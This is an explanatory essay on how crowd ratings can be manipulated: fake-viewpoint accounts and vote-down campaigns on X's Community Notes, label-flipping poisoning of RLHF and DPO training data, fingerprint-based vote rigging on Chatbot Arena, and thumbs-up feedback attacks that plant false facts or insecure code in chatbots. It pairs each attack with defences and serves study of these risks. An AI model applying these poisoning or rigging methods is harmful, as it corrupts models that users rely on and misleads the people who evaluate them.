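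Every note starts with the status "needs more ratings" and is visible only to contributors. As ratings arrive, an algorithm may change the status to "helpful", which shows the note to everyone under the post, or to "not helpful". Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Gaming Consensus* that contributors had given 126.9 million ratings to 1.85 million notes by January 2025. About 60% of the ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of the notes had "helpful" status, and 88.1% still needed more ratings.

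### Scoring agreement across viewpoints

The algorithm counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced the model that predicts the rating rater $u$ will give note $n$:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_uf_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is the rater's leniency. $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints with zero in the middle, so their product is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The algorithm derives this scale from the pattern of ratings alone, and on X the scale usually corresponds to political orientation. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's score, which is the helpfulness that leniency and shared viewpoint don't explain.

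The algorithm chooses all these numbers to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{ratings}}\Big[e_{un}^2+0.15\,\big(\mu^2+i_n^2+i_u^2\big)+0.03\,\big(f_n^2+f_u^2\big)\Big],$$

where $e_{un}$ is the difference between the actual rating and the predicted one. The penalty on a high note score is five times the penalty on a strong viewpoint. When either could explain a set of ratings, the algorithm therefore gives much of the credit to viewpoint.

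To become "helpful", a note needs a score of about 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, according to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*.

In a small example, left-leaning raters are at −0.5, right-leaning raters are at 0.5, and $\mu+i_u$ is 0.2 for every rater. Three sets of ratings give these results.

| Ratings | Share "helpful" | Note's score | Note's viewpoint | Shown? |
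|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the right, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.33 | 0.83 | No |
| The same 100, plus 20 "not helpful" from the left | 83% | 0.29 | 0.91 | No |
| 20 "helpful" from the right; 12 "helpful" and 8 "not helpful" from the left | 80% | 0.52 | 0.36 | Yes |

A note with 100 unanimous ratings fails, while one with 40 ratings, including eight objections, succeeds. Once the algorithm has estimated the raters' viewpoints, it in effect scores a note by fitting a line to its ratings, plotted against those viewpoints. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint, and the score is the line's height at zero minus the 0.2. When all the ratings come from one side, many lines fit them almost equally well, and the penalties lead the algorithm to choose a steep one that is low at zero. Ratings from the other side show whether the line really falls.

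### Acquiring a viewpoint

The algorithm learns a rater's viewpoint only from past ratings, so an attacker can choose what viewpoint an account will appear to have. In Selvam and colleagues' method, the attacker picks a target viewpoint, calculates how someone with that viewpoint would rate each existing note, and gives the nearest available rating. For example, suppose an account has a target viewpoint of −0.4 and there are two notes with a score of 0.3. The first note has a viewpoint of 0.8, so the predicted rating is $0.2+0.3-0.32=0.18$ and the account rates it "not helpful". The second has a viewpoint of −0.8, which raises the prediction to 0.82, so the account rates it "helpful".

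X publishes its ratings after a 48-hour delay, so the attacker has to guess the numbers for newer notes. Selvam and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict them from a note's text. In a simulation, 100 accounts rated 100 notes each and ended up with viewpoint scores spread from −0.4 to 0.4.

The accounts then rate the target note "helpful". In the example with 100 right-leaning supporters, adding five accounts with left-leaning histories raises the score from 0.33 to 0.51 and lowers the viewpoint to 0.46. The note passes, although no real left-leaning person has supported it.

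To find out how many real notes are this vulnerable, Selvam and colleagues took notes less than two weeks old and calculated how many added ratings would lift each above 0.40. Among notes that scored below the median of 0.24, fewer than ten added ratings were enough for up to 10.7% if the attacker could use any viewpoint from −1 to 1, and for 7.0% if the attacker was limited to the range that the simulated accounts reached. Among all notes scoring below 0.40, the figures were 31.6% and 27.2%, because notes closer to the threshold are much easier to push over it. No note that scored below −0.05 could be lifted above 0.40 with so few ratings.

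Ten contributor accounts would cost an estimated total of about $30.50, nearly all of it for phone plans at $3 a month. Each would cost far more than the ten cents that Cambridge researchers found for verifying an ordinary X account, because contributors need a phone number from a trusted carrier. Accounts must also be at least six months old, so an attacker has to plan ahead or obtain old ones.

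The calculations also showed that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score under this formula. If 100 raters at 0.5 call a note helpful and one rater at 1 calls it unhelpful, the fitted line tilts, and its height at zero rises from 0.33 to 0.37. An attacker could exploit this, and an honest critic could unintentionally help a note.

### Checks around the formula

Selvam and colleagues tested only the central formula, but X adds other checks. According to its page on contributor scores, new raters must make at least ten ratings before any of them can count. X also discards raters whose ratings match the eventual status of notes less than two thirds of the time. An attacker building a viewpoint has to give many plausible ratings anyway, so neither rule is much of an obstacle.

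Under the ranking rules that X (2025) published, a note's status depends partly on the reasons raters give. If raters who would not be expected to call a note "incorrect" do so surprisingly often, the note needs a higher score, and X may block it. X also waits at least 30 minutes before giving a note "helpful" status, and can extend the delay to up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note will lose that status. The model's inputs include whether the ratings came in a burst.

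X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the scale. This barely affects the attack, since the attacker's accounts are already on both sides. Checks for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes are a bigger obstacle for an attacker who reuses accounts. X recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, which could exclude the attacker's accounts if they rate very often.

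Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, added another defence to the live system. Contributors can rate any note they like, but X also asks some of them to rate particular notes. The new check calculates a second score from those requested ratings alone and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can affect the second score only if X happens to ask their accounts to rate the note, so, as with randomly assigned crowd work, they can no longer put every false label where it matters most. If X asked 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the estimated cost from $30 to roughly $3,000.

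### Voting a note down

The check on requested ratings, the delay and the four-rating minimum can all stop a note from appearing, but none of them restores a note that false ratings have hidden. The design also makes it easier to hide a note than to get one shown, because a note needs support from both sides and an attacker has to undermine the support of only one.

In the example with 40 ratings, eight accounts with right-leaning histories could lower the score from 0.52 to just under 0.40 by rating the note "not helpful". The accounts would look like conservatives who had doubts about a note that other conservatives liked.

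Truong and colleagues ran X's open code on simulated ratings to measure this kind of attack. Each simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, with the numbers of ratings per note and per rater modelled on X's. Because they had created the notes, the researchers knew which were truly helpful. Some raters were "bad", meaning they treated helpful notes as unhelpful.

When about 12% of raters did this to every helpful note, the system published no helpful notes. The system filters out unreliable raters by checking whether their ratings match the outcomes, but those ratings also help decide the outcomes. The filter worked when there were few bad raters. Above 12%, the outcomes moved towards the bad raters' ratings, so the filter no longer detected them. Colluding crowd workers can distort estimates of accuracy in the same way.

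Bad raters who targeted only notes with one political leaning could hide every helpful note on that side, but only if they made up about 20% of all raters. The share of targeted notes that were published fell from around 20% to around 1%, while notes on the other side were unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could hide 90% of the targeted notes.

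The simulated raters were unreliable across a whole class of notes. About 1.3 million people have rated at least one note on X, so 12% would be more than 150,000 accounts. An attacker targeting one note needs far fewer, because contributors choose what to rate and most of them rate little. Nudo and colleagues found that about 20% of raters supply 80% of all ratings, and that the most active raters are more politically polarised and keep returning to the same authors' posts. When they reran the algorithm, leaving out a few dozen of these raters was often enough to change which notes appeared.

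### Notes that disappear

Some evidence points to real campaigns. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, identified five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election to protect posts by the Conservative Party and its candidates. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on those posts "not helpful" and wrote their own notes saying that no correction was needed. An unusually high share of notes on 84 posts lost their public status. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts and says their arguments were not always wrong.

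In another campaign, which used real people, a channel on the messaging app Telegram asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note "not helpful", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The note had become public about three hours after the post it fact-checked, and it stopped being public about a day after the appeal. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

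A note's disappearance does not prove that such an appeal worked, since many notes disappear anyway. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that became public between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later disappeared. The number of ratings rose sharply once a note was visible. Contributors who usually agreed with the note's author became more supportive, and those who usually disagreed became more negative. When the researchers recalculated the outcomes, this negative reaction appeared to explain a substantial part of the disappearances.

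Chuai and colleagues point out that the reaction may be organic or adversarial. A public note reaches people who would never have looked for it, and some of them will sincerely think it unfair. An organised group also has a reason to act when the note becomes public, because the note then starts to do damage.

### Disagreement and deceit

Sincere raters can keep a correct note hidden without organising. In June 2026, posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. He had received 21,870 of them, but an automated news feed had added the candidates' votes in two steps a minute apart. Contributors and AI programs submitted more than 50 notes, and none became public. Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) reports that the notes had plenty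 of ratings but that raters could not agree. Because a note needs support from both sides, either side can block it, even when anyone can look up the facts.

In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the algorithm failed to publish 30% to 40% of helpful notes even when all raters were honest and unpolarised. When honest raters differed greatly in leniency, it failed to publish more than 80%.

Rating data alone often can't distinguish such disagreement from an attack. If ten accounts with left-leaning histories support a note popular on the right, they may belong to ten people persuaded by its sources, or to one person who chose every earlier rating to make the accounts look left-leaning. The algorithm computes the same results from the same ratings in either case. Crowd workers who copy honest behaviour are also hard to detect, but an operator can at least check their answers. Helpfulness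 is harder to check because it is a judgment, and two honest people can agree that a note is accurate but disagree about whether the post needed it.

Patterns across many notes are better evidence, but they are also ambiguous. Accounts that always rate together may have one owner, or they may belong to strangers who follow the same politicians. According to Social Media Today, X treats a group of ratings that it considers coordinated as if they came from one user. This does little harm to an honest partisan group, since many ratings from one side add little to a note's score anyway. It could do more harm if X mistook agreement between the two sides for coordination.

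Some behaviour falls between honesty and deceit. The *Guide to Community Notes Rating*, written for fans of the band BTS, advises them to rate notes on varied topics so that they count as having a diverse background. Fans who follow this advice may rate every note sincerely, but they are also building a rating history to help their own notes later.

People also allege manipulation when they merely dislike the result. In February 2025, X's owner, Elon Musk, said governments and traditional media were increasingly gaming Community Notes. Engadget's *Elon Musk wants to 'fix' Community Notes on X* (2025) links the complaint to notes about Ukraine's president and a poll that Musk did not believe.

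Evidence from outside the ratings can settle some cases. The Telegram message shows that somebody asked for votes, but not which subscribers would have voted the same way without it. Requesting ratings from a random sample of contributors also helps. If they like a note much less than the people who sought it out do, those who sought it out are unusual in some way, though not necessarily dishonest.

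### What openness and accuracy studies can establish

X publishes the code and the ratings, so anyone can rerun the algorithm, and most research on its weaknesses depends on this access. Selvam and colleagues found their attack through the open data, and X deployed a defence before they published the attack. Attackers benefit from the open data too. Processing the text of every note to train the prediction model would cost at most $20. X could raise that cost only by publishing less, and outside researchers would then find fewer problems.

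Despite their criticisms, Truong and colleagues cite studies that found published notes to be generally accurate, and others that found notes to reduce the spread of misleading posts. An earlier version of Birdwatch used a simple majority threshold, which an attacker could meet with enough fake accounts of any kind.

Studies of only published notes would miss an attack that hides accurate ones. Truong and colleagues cite an estimate that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it. To detect suppression, researchers would also have to check a sample of unpublished notes and see whether accurate notes go unpublished more often for one party or politician.

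### Ratings that steer an AI writer

Since late 2025, X has also let AI programs write notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that only people rate these notes, through the same process as any others. Notes with many ratings are usually harder to manipulate because honest ratings can outweigh false ones, so AI programs could still help an attacker if the number of notes grows faster than the number of ratings. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews that company's moderation, warns that AI also makes it easier to create and run networks of accounts that could manipulate ratings, as The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* reports.

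Since February 2026, when a contributor on X requests a note, an AI program drafts one, and other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), the system reviews this input and decides whether a new version would be a meaningful improvement. Ratings can therefore influence a note's wording as well as whether people see it. A group without enough votes to hide a correction might still be able to get its wording weakened.

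## Preference labels that train chatbots

X's note-writing program uses ratings to revise one draft at a time, but companies that build chatbots use them to train the model itself. A false rating can therefore affect the answers other people receive for months. Most of the ratings used to train chatbots are preference labels, which record which of two answers a person judged better.

### From comparisons to a chatbot

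Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has two stages. The developer first trains a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then trains the chatbot to give answers with high scores. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, set out the standard version, which relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two answers have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, a person prefers A with probability

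$$\Pr(A\text{ preferred})=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The reward model's predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, gives the higher-scoring answer an 80% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If people preferred answer style A in 80 of 100 comparisons on a topic, and nothing else in the data affects the result, the reward model gives A a lead of $\ln 4$.

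In the second stage, a penalty discourages the chatbot from moving far from the model it started as. The best trade-off is to give answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the size of the penalty. Suppose the starting model used styles A and B equally often. With $\beta=1$, the trained chatbot uses A 80% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the value in Kusaka and colleagues' experiments, the odds are $4^{10}$, about a million to one.

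Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves out the reward model. It uses the same relation in reverse: since the best chatbot follows from the rewards, a chatbot's own probabilities imply a reward for each answer. For a comparison in which someone preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, DPO minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

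Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, relative to the starting model. In theory, both methods produce the same chatbot, so a false label does the same damage with either.

### Thirty-one labels

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, and the 100 on one topic favour style A by 80 to 20. If random errors flip 20% of the labels, about 16 of the 80 and 4 of the 20 change, leaving 68 in favour of A. An attacker who flips 31 of the 80, which is 0.31% of the dataset, leaves 49 in favour of A and so reverses the majority on that topic.

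| Labels on the topic | In favour of A | A's lead in reward | Chatbot uses A, $\beta=1$ | Chatbot uses A, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80 | 1.39 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 20% flipped at random | 68 | 0.75 | 68% | over 99.9% |
| 31 flipped by an attacker | 49 | −0.04 | 49% | 40% |
| 40 flipped by an attacker | 40 | −0.41 | 40% | 2% |

When $\beta$ is small, the random flips barely change the chatbot, because A still has a clear majority. But once the attacker has reversed the majority, nine more flips nearly eliminate style A.

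An attacker who can only add comparisons needs 61 of them to outvote the 80. Flipping existing labels takes about half as many, because each flip removes a label from one side and adds it to the other.

The example assumes that labels on other topics have no effect on this one. In a real reward model they do, because the model scores all answers using the same features, such as length or politeness, and an attacker can sometimes exploit that.

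### From longer answers to chosen flips

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) summarises two early experiments showing that such attacks work. In RankPoison, from 2023, a malicious annotator reversed selected preference labels so that the trained model wrote noticeably longer answers, with little other effect on its alignment. Length is a convenient target because it is easy to measure. PoisonBench, from 2024, tested a wide range of models with poisoned comparisons meant to make them mention a particular brand or politician, or to make them less helpful when a trigger appeared. Small amounts of poisoned data changed the models' behaviour, and the models often reacted to variations of the trigger not seen in training.

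In some of these early studies, the attacker could replace or add whole comparisons, including the answers. Kusaka and colleagues studied an annotator who can change only the labels, which they consider more realistic, and asked how few labels the attacker would need to flip.

Their method exploits the fact that different sets of labels can produce the same reward model. Suppose a reward model looks only at how many words longer one answer is than the other. Ten flips on comparisons where the preferred answer is 10 words longer then have exactly the same effect as one flip where it is 100 words longer. Real reward models use thousands of features, but the principle is the same. If $\phi_i$ is the difference between the two answers' features in comparison $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the share of annotators who preferred the first answer, the trained reward model depends on the labels only through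 the sum

$$\sum_i\theta_i\,\phi_i.$$

An attacker can therefore take any existing attack and search for the smallest change in the labels that gives the same sum. The calculation is exact only if training leaves the features unchanged and the attacker can set each $\theta_i$ to any value. The attacker also needs to see the whole dataset and know the features.

Kusaka and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 3.8 to 13 billion parameters, training each in full with DPO. They began with a RankPoison attack that flipped 5% of the labels.

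| Dataset and model | Labels flipped by the cheaper attack | Increase in answer length, original attack | Increase in answer length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 4.3% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 4.5% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 4.6% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 3.5% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 3.5% | 108% | 87% |
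| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 4.0% | 163% | 127% |

The method reduced the number of false labels needed by more on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 comparisons, than on the previous dataset, which has 73,907, because more comparisons give the attacker more ways to reach the same sum. It gave no reduction on a third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than the models had features. The smaller attack on HH-RLHF was also weaker, and even at 3.5% it needed about 5,600 false labels, which is more than would usually get through because of a single careless hiring decision. Making all answers longer is a much broader goal than changing answers on one topic.

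An attacker can also pick comparisons by their subject. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons about safety. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features people can interpret, and found 32 features related to safety, such as refusing a harmful request. They ranked the comparisons by how much safer the preferred answer looked on these features and flipped the labels at the top of the list. Flipping a small share substantially lowered the reward models' safety scores but barely affected their scores on ordinary chat, so a developer who tested only ordinary chat would have missed the attack. Discarding the comparisons at the bottom of the list improved safety, so the ranking can also be used for defence.

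### Flips that add up to a target

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out which labels to flip to steer DPO towards a chatbot of the attacker's choice. They analysed a simplified chatbot that chooses among answers by adding up weighted features. Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each correction. In this model, flipping a label always changes the gradient by the same amount,

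$$v_i=\beta\,\big(\psi(y_w)-\psi(y_l)\big),$$

where $\psi$ stands for an answer's features. The change doesn't depend on how far training has got. The attacker can therefore calculate the total change needed to make training settle on the target, and then look for a set of flips whose changes add up to it.

Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard in general, but approximate methods can work well. Yang and colleagues tested two on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In a group of 50 comparisons, both methods found exactly the seven flips that led to the target, and the faster one took about a seventh of a millisecond. The retrained model was 19 times further from the one trained on the original labels than from the target. They also ran the faster method on 401 comparisons, where the target required ten flips, or 2.5% of the labels. The method worked better when the comparisons differed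 more from one another.

In each test, the researchers first chose which labels to flip, then used the resulting model as the target. A successful attack was therefore certain to exist, and the tests measured whether the methods could find it. The results don't show that an attacker could reach any target with seven flips.

The same analysis can rule out attacks. Features in this model have a length of at most 1, so if the total change needed has length $G$, an attack needs at least $G/(2\beta)$ flips to produce it exactly. A sharper test also considers how closely the individual changes align in direction. It can prove that no attack within a given budget reaches the target exactly, but it cannot prove that such an attack exists.

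A theoretical result also favors the defender. Nika and colleagues (2025), cited by Yang and colleagues, found that an attacker who misleads this kind of training by adding comparisons needs to add a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. Unlike the backdoor that took only about 250 documents, this kind of attack has to outweigh the honest labels.

Adding comparisons to the dataset therefore protects a topic only if they concern that topic. If the 100 comparisons in the example become 1,000, still divided four to one, the attacker must flip 301 labels or add 601 comparisons. If the developer instead adds 90,000 comparisons on other topics, and these don't affect the first one, flipping 31 labels still reverses the preference.

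### Correcting for random flips

Most robust versions of RLHF and DPO address random errors or changes in the kind of data, including a method that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024. The basic correction for random flips follows from the arithmetic above. If chance flips a share $\eta$ of the labels, then

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{observed share}-\eta}{1-2\eta}.$$

With $\eta=0.2$, the correction changes an observed 68% to 80%, the honest preference. It is guaranteed to give the right answer on average if the flips are random and the developer knows their rate.

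Even then, the correction magnifies chance variation, so a difference of three labels in 100 becomes a difference of five. It does more harm if the developer expects 20% of the labels to be wrong and none are. If 80% of these honest labels favor style A, the correction raises that share to 100%, and the developer trains the reward model as if nobody preferred style B.

The correction doesn't help against the attacker with 31 flips. It turns 49% into 48%, which slightly strengthens the false majority. A lower assumed rate changes the figure less but doesn't restore the honest result, because a share below 50% stays below 50% after correction at any assumed rate under one half.

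### Limiting chosen flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) proposed a defence against label flips chosen by an attacker. The developer assumes that at most $K$ labels are false. The method, Trim-K, gives each comparison an impact score, which is the length of the change $v_i$ that flipping its label would cause. It then removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores before training, without trying to identify which labels are false. An attacker can't change a comparison's score by flipping its label, because the score depends only on how much the two answers differ.

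The guarantee covers every attack with at most $K$ flips, for the same simplified kind of chatbot. If the dataset has $N$ comparisons and the highest impact score left after trimming is $\delta$, the false labels can change the average gradient by at most

$$\frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

The developer must add to this the change from deleting honest comparisons, which happens even without an attack and can be as large as $4\beta K/N$. If training also stays within a limited region around the starting model, the two together limit how far the finished chatbot can move. The guarantee is lost if $K$ is set too low, but setting it too high throws away more honest data. Comparisons with very different answers may also be the most informative. A softer version, Soft-Trim-K, gives these comparisons less weight instead of deleting them.

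Yang and colleagues tested both versions on 160,000 comparisons with 48,000 of the labels flipped, a deliberately severe rate of 30%. They measured the damage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the trained model gives the same probabilities as one trained on honest labels. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the highest impact, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for the softer version and 0.018 for full trimming. The defence suited this attack well because it deleted exactly the comparisons that the attacker had flipped.

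It helped much less against the targeted attack from the May paper. Combining trimming with a penalty for moving away from the starting model worked best against that attack. The penalty alone gave a divergence of 0.130, and adding full trimming reduced it to 0.118. In tests on three datasets, the combination beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were false. With fewer false labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack, so an operator who expects a fraction of a percent of false labels might be better off without it.

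Trimming may not protect a single topic either. In the example with 31 flips, Trim-K deletes the 31 comparisons, out of 10,000, whose answers differ most. If these concern other topics, all the attacker's flips stay in the data. The guarantee still holds, because 31 flips can change the average gradient only slightly, but nearly all of that change may fall on one topic. The limit on overall accuracy in the theory of chosen flips may fail to protect a single topic for the same reason. If the developer knows which topic to check, having someone review a sample of its labels would be more useful.

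### Votes on anonymous models

The attackers described so far could see the dataset and often pick any label in it. Members of the public can do less, but they supply many preference labels on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site fits the Bradley–Terry formula to all the votes and ranks the finished chatbots by their scores. A high rank is valuable publicity, so a company has an obvious reason to cheat.

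Models have recognisable habits of wording, so an attacker can favour one even when voters aren't told which model wrote each answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how an attacker can send prompts to the models in advance, collect their answers and train a simple program on the words they use. The program identified which model wrote a new answer with more than 95% accuracy. A company promoting its own model could also put a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in its answers to make them identifiable.

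Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained a program to identify which of 25 models had written an answer. It was right about 79% of the time on new prompts. They also tested it on answers they had collected from three models through Chatbot Arena. With prompts it hadn't seen in training, it recognised all 30 answers from two of the models and 22 of 30 from the third. On a different set of prompts, it recognised 25 to 27 of 30 from each model.

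Once the attacker can recognise the target model, they can vote for it whenever it appears. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, roughly a thousand votes can change the ranking if the site has no bot protection or similar defences. This estimate, from an offline simulation run with the site's developers, leaves out the battles in which the target doesn't appear. The site has over 190 models, so any one of them appears in only about 1% of battles. Counting every battle, Min and colleagues estimate that moving a model up one place takes over 10,000 battles near the bottom of the ranking and over 20,000 near the top.

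### Rigging the other 99%

Min and colleagues found a more efficient method. It uses every battle, because a vote between two models also affects the scores of others. Suppose the target is just behind a rival whose score comes largely from wins over model X. When X meets another model, a vote against X lowers X's score. The rival's wins over X then count for less, so the rival's score falls too.

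They simulated this by adding votes to about 1.7 million real ones covering 129 models. With 20,000 rigged votes, voting only for the target raised it by about four places on average, and rigging every battle raised it by about ten. A few hundred votes were sometimes enough to gain a place. The table shows how many places one model, initially 92nd, gained under harder conditions. The attacker in the third column has the site's past votes, and the attacker in the last column has only the published scores.

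| Condition | Voting only for the target | Rigging every battle, with past votes | Rigging every battle, with scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker can't identify the models in half of the battles | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Target never appears | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Honest users add 100,000 votes | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Site discards surprising results | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Since the attacker did about as well with the published scores alone, keeping past votes secret would give little protection.

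The last row shows a defence that Min and colleagues tested, in which the site discards a vote if the losing model's past record gave it more than a 70% chance of winning. This reduced the gain but did not eliminate it, and it also removes honest votes. A model that really beats a stronger one 25% of the time would lose credit for those wins, and a model that had improved would rise less easily.

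Another defence looks for accounts that vote abnormally. An attacker with access to past votes could reduce detection to 20% by voting normally in about a fifth of battles, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. Suspending accounts that repeat the same choice many times cut the gain by 80% for attackers who abstained whenever the target was absent. But an attacker can avoid that pattern by casting ordinary votes when the target is absent.

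These defences are more useful if each attacker has only a few accounts. Before the 2025 study, Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on voting rates and malicious-user detection, and its developers were adding a login and another bot test. Such checks make attacks harder, but how much harder depends on how well they work. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes sending 100 prompts to the live site automatically in October 2024 and getting past both of its bot checks. In the paper's simulation on 55,000 real comparisons, giving attackers 10% of the votes substantially changed the rankings.

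### New models and extra models

An attacker can raise a new model's score more easily because the model has fewer honest votes. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site waits for at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before listing a public model. Suppose a model has won 500 of its first 1,000 battles against opponents of equal strength. An attacker who adds 100 wins raises its score by about 32 points on the site's scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The same 100 wins would raise a model with 20,000 votes and the same win rate by less than 2 points.

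LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, publishes its ranking code, part of its vote data and a log of changes to its method, so outsiders can check the calculation and look for suspicious patterns in the released votes.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) reported that rankings of this kind are still highly vulnerable, and not only to false votes. A company can also enter prompts that suit its model or add irrelevant models to the ranking. For example, suppose models A and B are tied, each having won 50 of their 100 battles against each other. Someone then adds a weak model C, which loses 90 of 100 battles to A but only 60 of 100 to B. A now has 140 wins and B has 110, so the formula ranks A first, even though A's record against B hasn't changed.

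Every vote in that example may be honest, so checks for bots and dishonest accounts can't prevent the attack. A site would also have to control which models enter or how much their battles count. Fleisig and colleagues propose separate safeguards against false votes, chosen prompts and added models. Their findings apply to any ranking that uses the Bradley–Terry formula and lets outsiders choose the prompts, cast votes or submit models.

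### Thumbs-up for a false answer

Companies use clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot's interface for training, so these clicks can change the chatbot itself, whereas rigged votes on a leaderboard change its reputation. Users can't edit the answers they rate, which seems to prevent anyone from teaching the model something it would never write.

An attacker who rates a chatbot's answers can reward a false answer only if the model produces it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get one. The attacker asks the model to toss a coin and give a true answer for heads and a false one for tails. In the paper's example, the false answer is that a "wag" is an African jungle animal that likes apples, though no such animal exists. The attacker then gives the false answer a thumbs-up and the true one a thumbs-down. The coin toss is there to vary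 the answers, because if the model always gave the false answer to that prompt, rewarding it would teach the model little. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, though the researchers didn't train that model.

They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker, using a method that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model then had to choose between two statements about the wag, without any mention of a coin. It chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. Adding the question "What is a Wag?" to the attacker's prompts raised this to 65%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

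The same approach raised the model's acceptance of false financial news from 34% to 81%. The number of false ratings mattered most, as with the documents that plant a backdoor. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the honest ratings didn't cancel the false ones because they had little to do with financial news. The 31 flips in the earlier example succeed for the same reason.

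The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 false ratings in a set of 5,000, it still gave its original kind of answer about invented animals and financial news. False content appeared only when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were false, and then in 16% of answers. Tests that make the model choose between two statements therefore exaggerate what ordinary users would see. The model was also more resistant when trained with DPO, choosing the false statement 11% of the time and including false content in 5% of open answers. These figures are far lower than those for the first method, although Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable.

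Insecure code was an exception. The attacker rewarded code that switches off the check on a website's identity, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. After training on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them false, the model switched off the check in 60% of its solutions to open programming tasks. A model can already write such code, so the ratings only have to make it more common. That seems easier than teaching a new fact, and it may be more dangerous, because a user who receives a working program has little reason to look for the flaw.

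### Checking feedback before training

A company could exclude from training any ratings on prompts that dictate the answer. In the coin attack, the prompt contains the false sentence word for word, so a program could find it by comparing the prompt with the response. But people also ask chatbots to correct or shorten their own writing, and a strict filter would discard honest ratings on those tasks. An attacker could also try prompts that lead to the false answer without quoting it.

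Limiting how many ratings each account can contribute would also help, as it does for spam reports, but an attacker could get around the limit by buying more accounts. For code, the company can run a security scanner on answers before rewarding them. That check doesn't rely on users, but no comparable tool exists for most factual claims.

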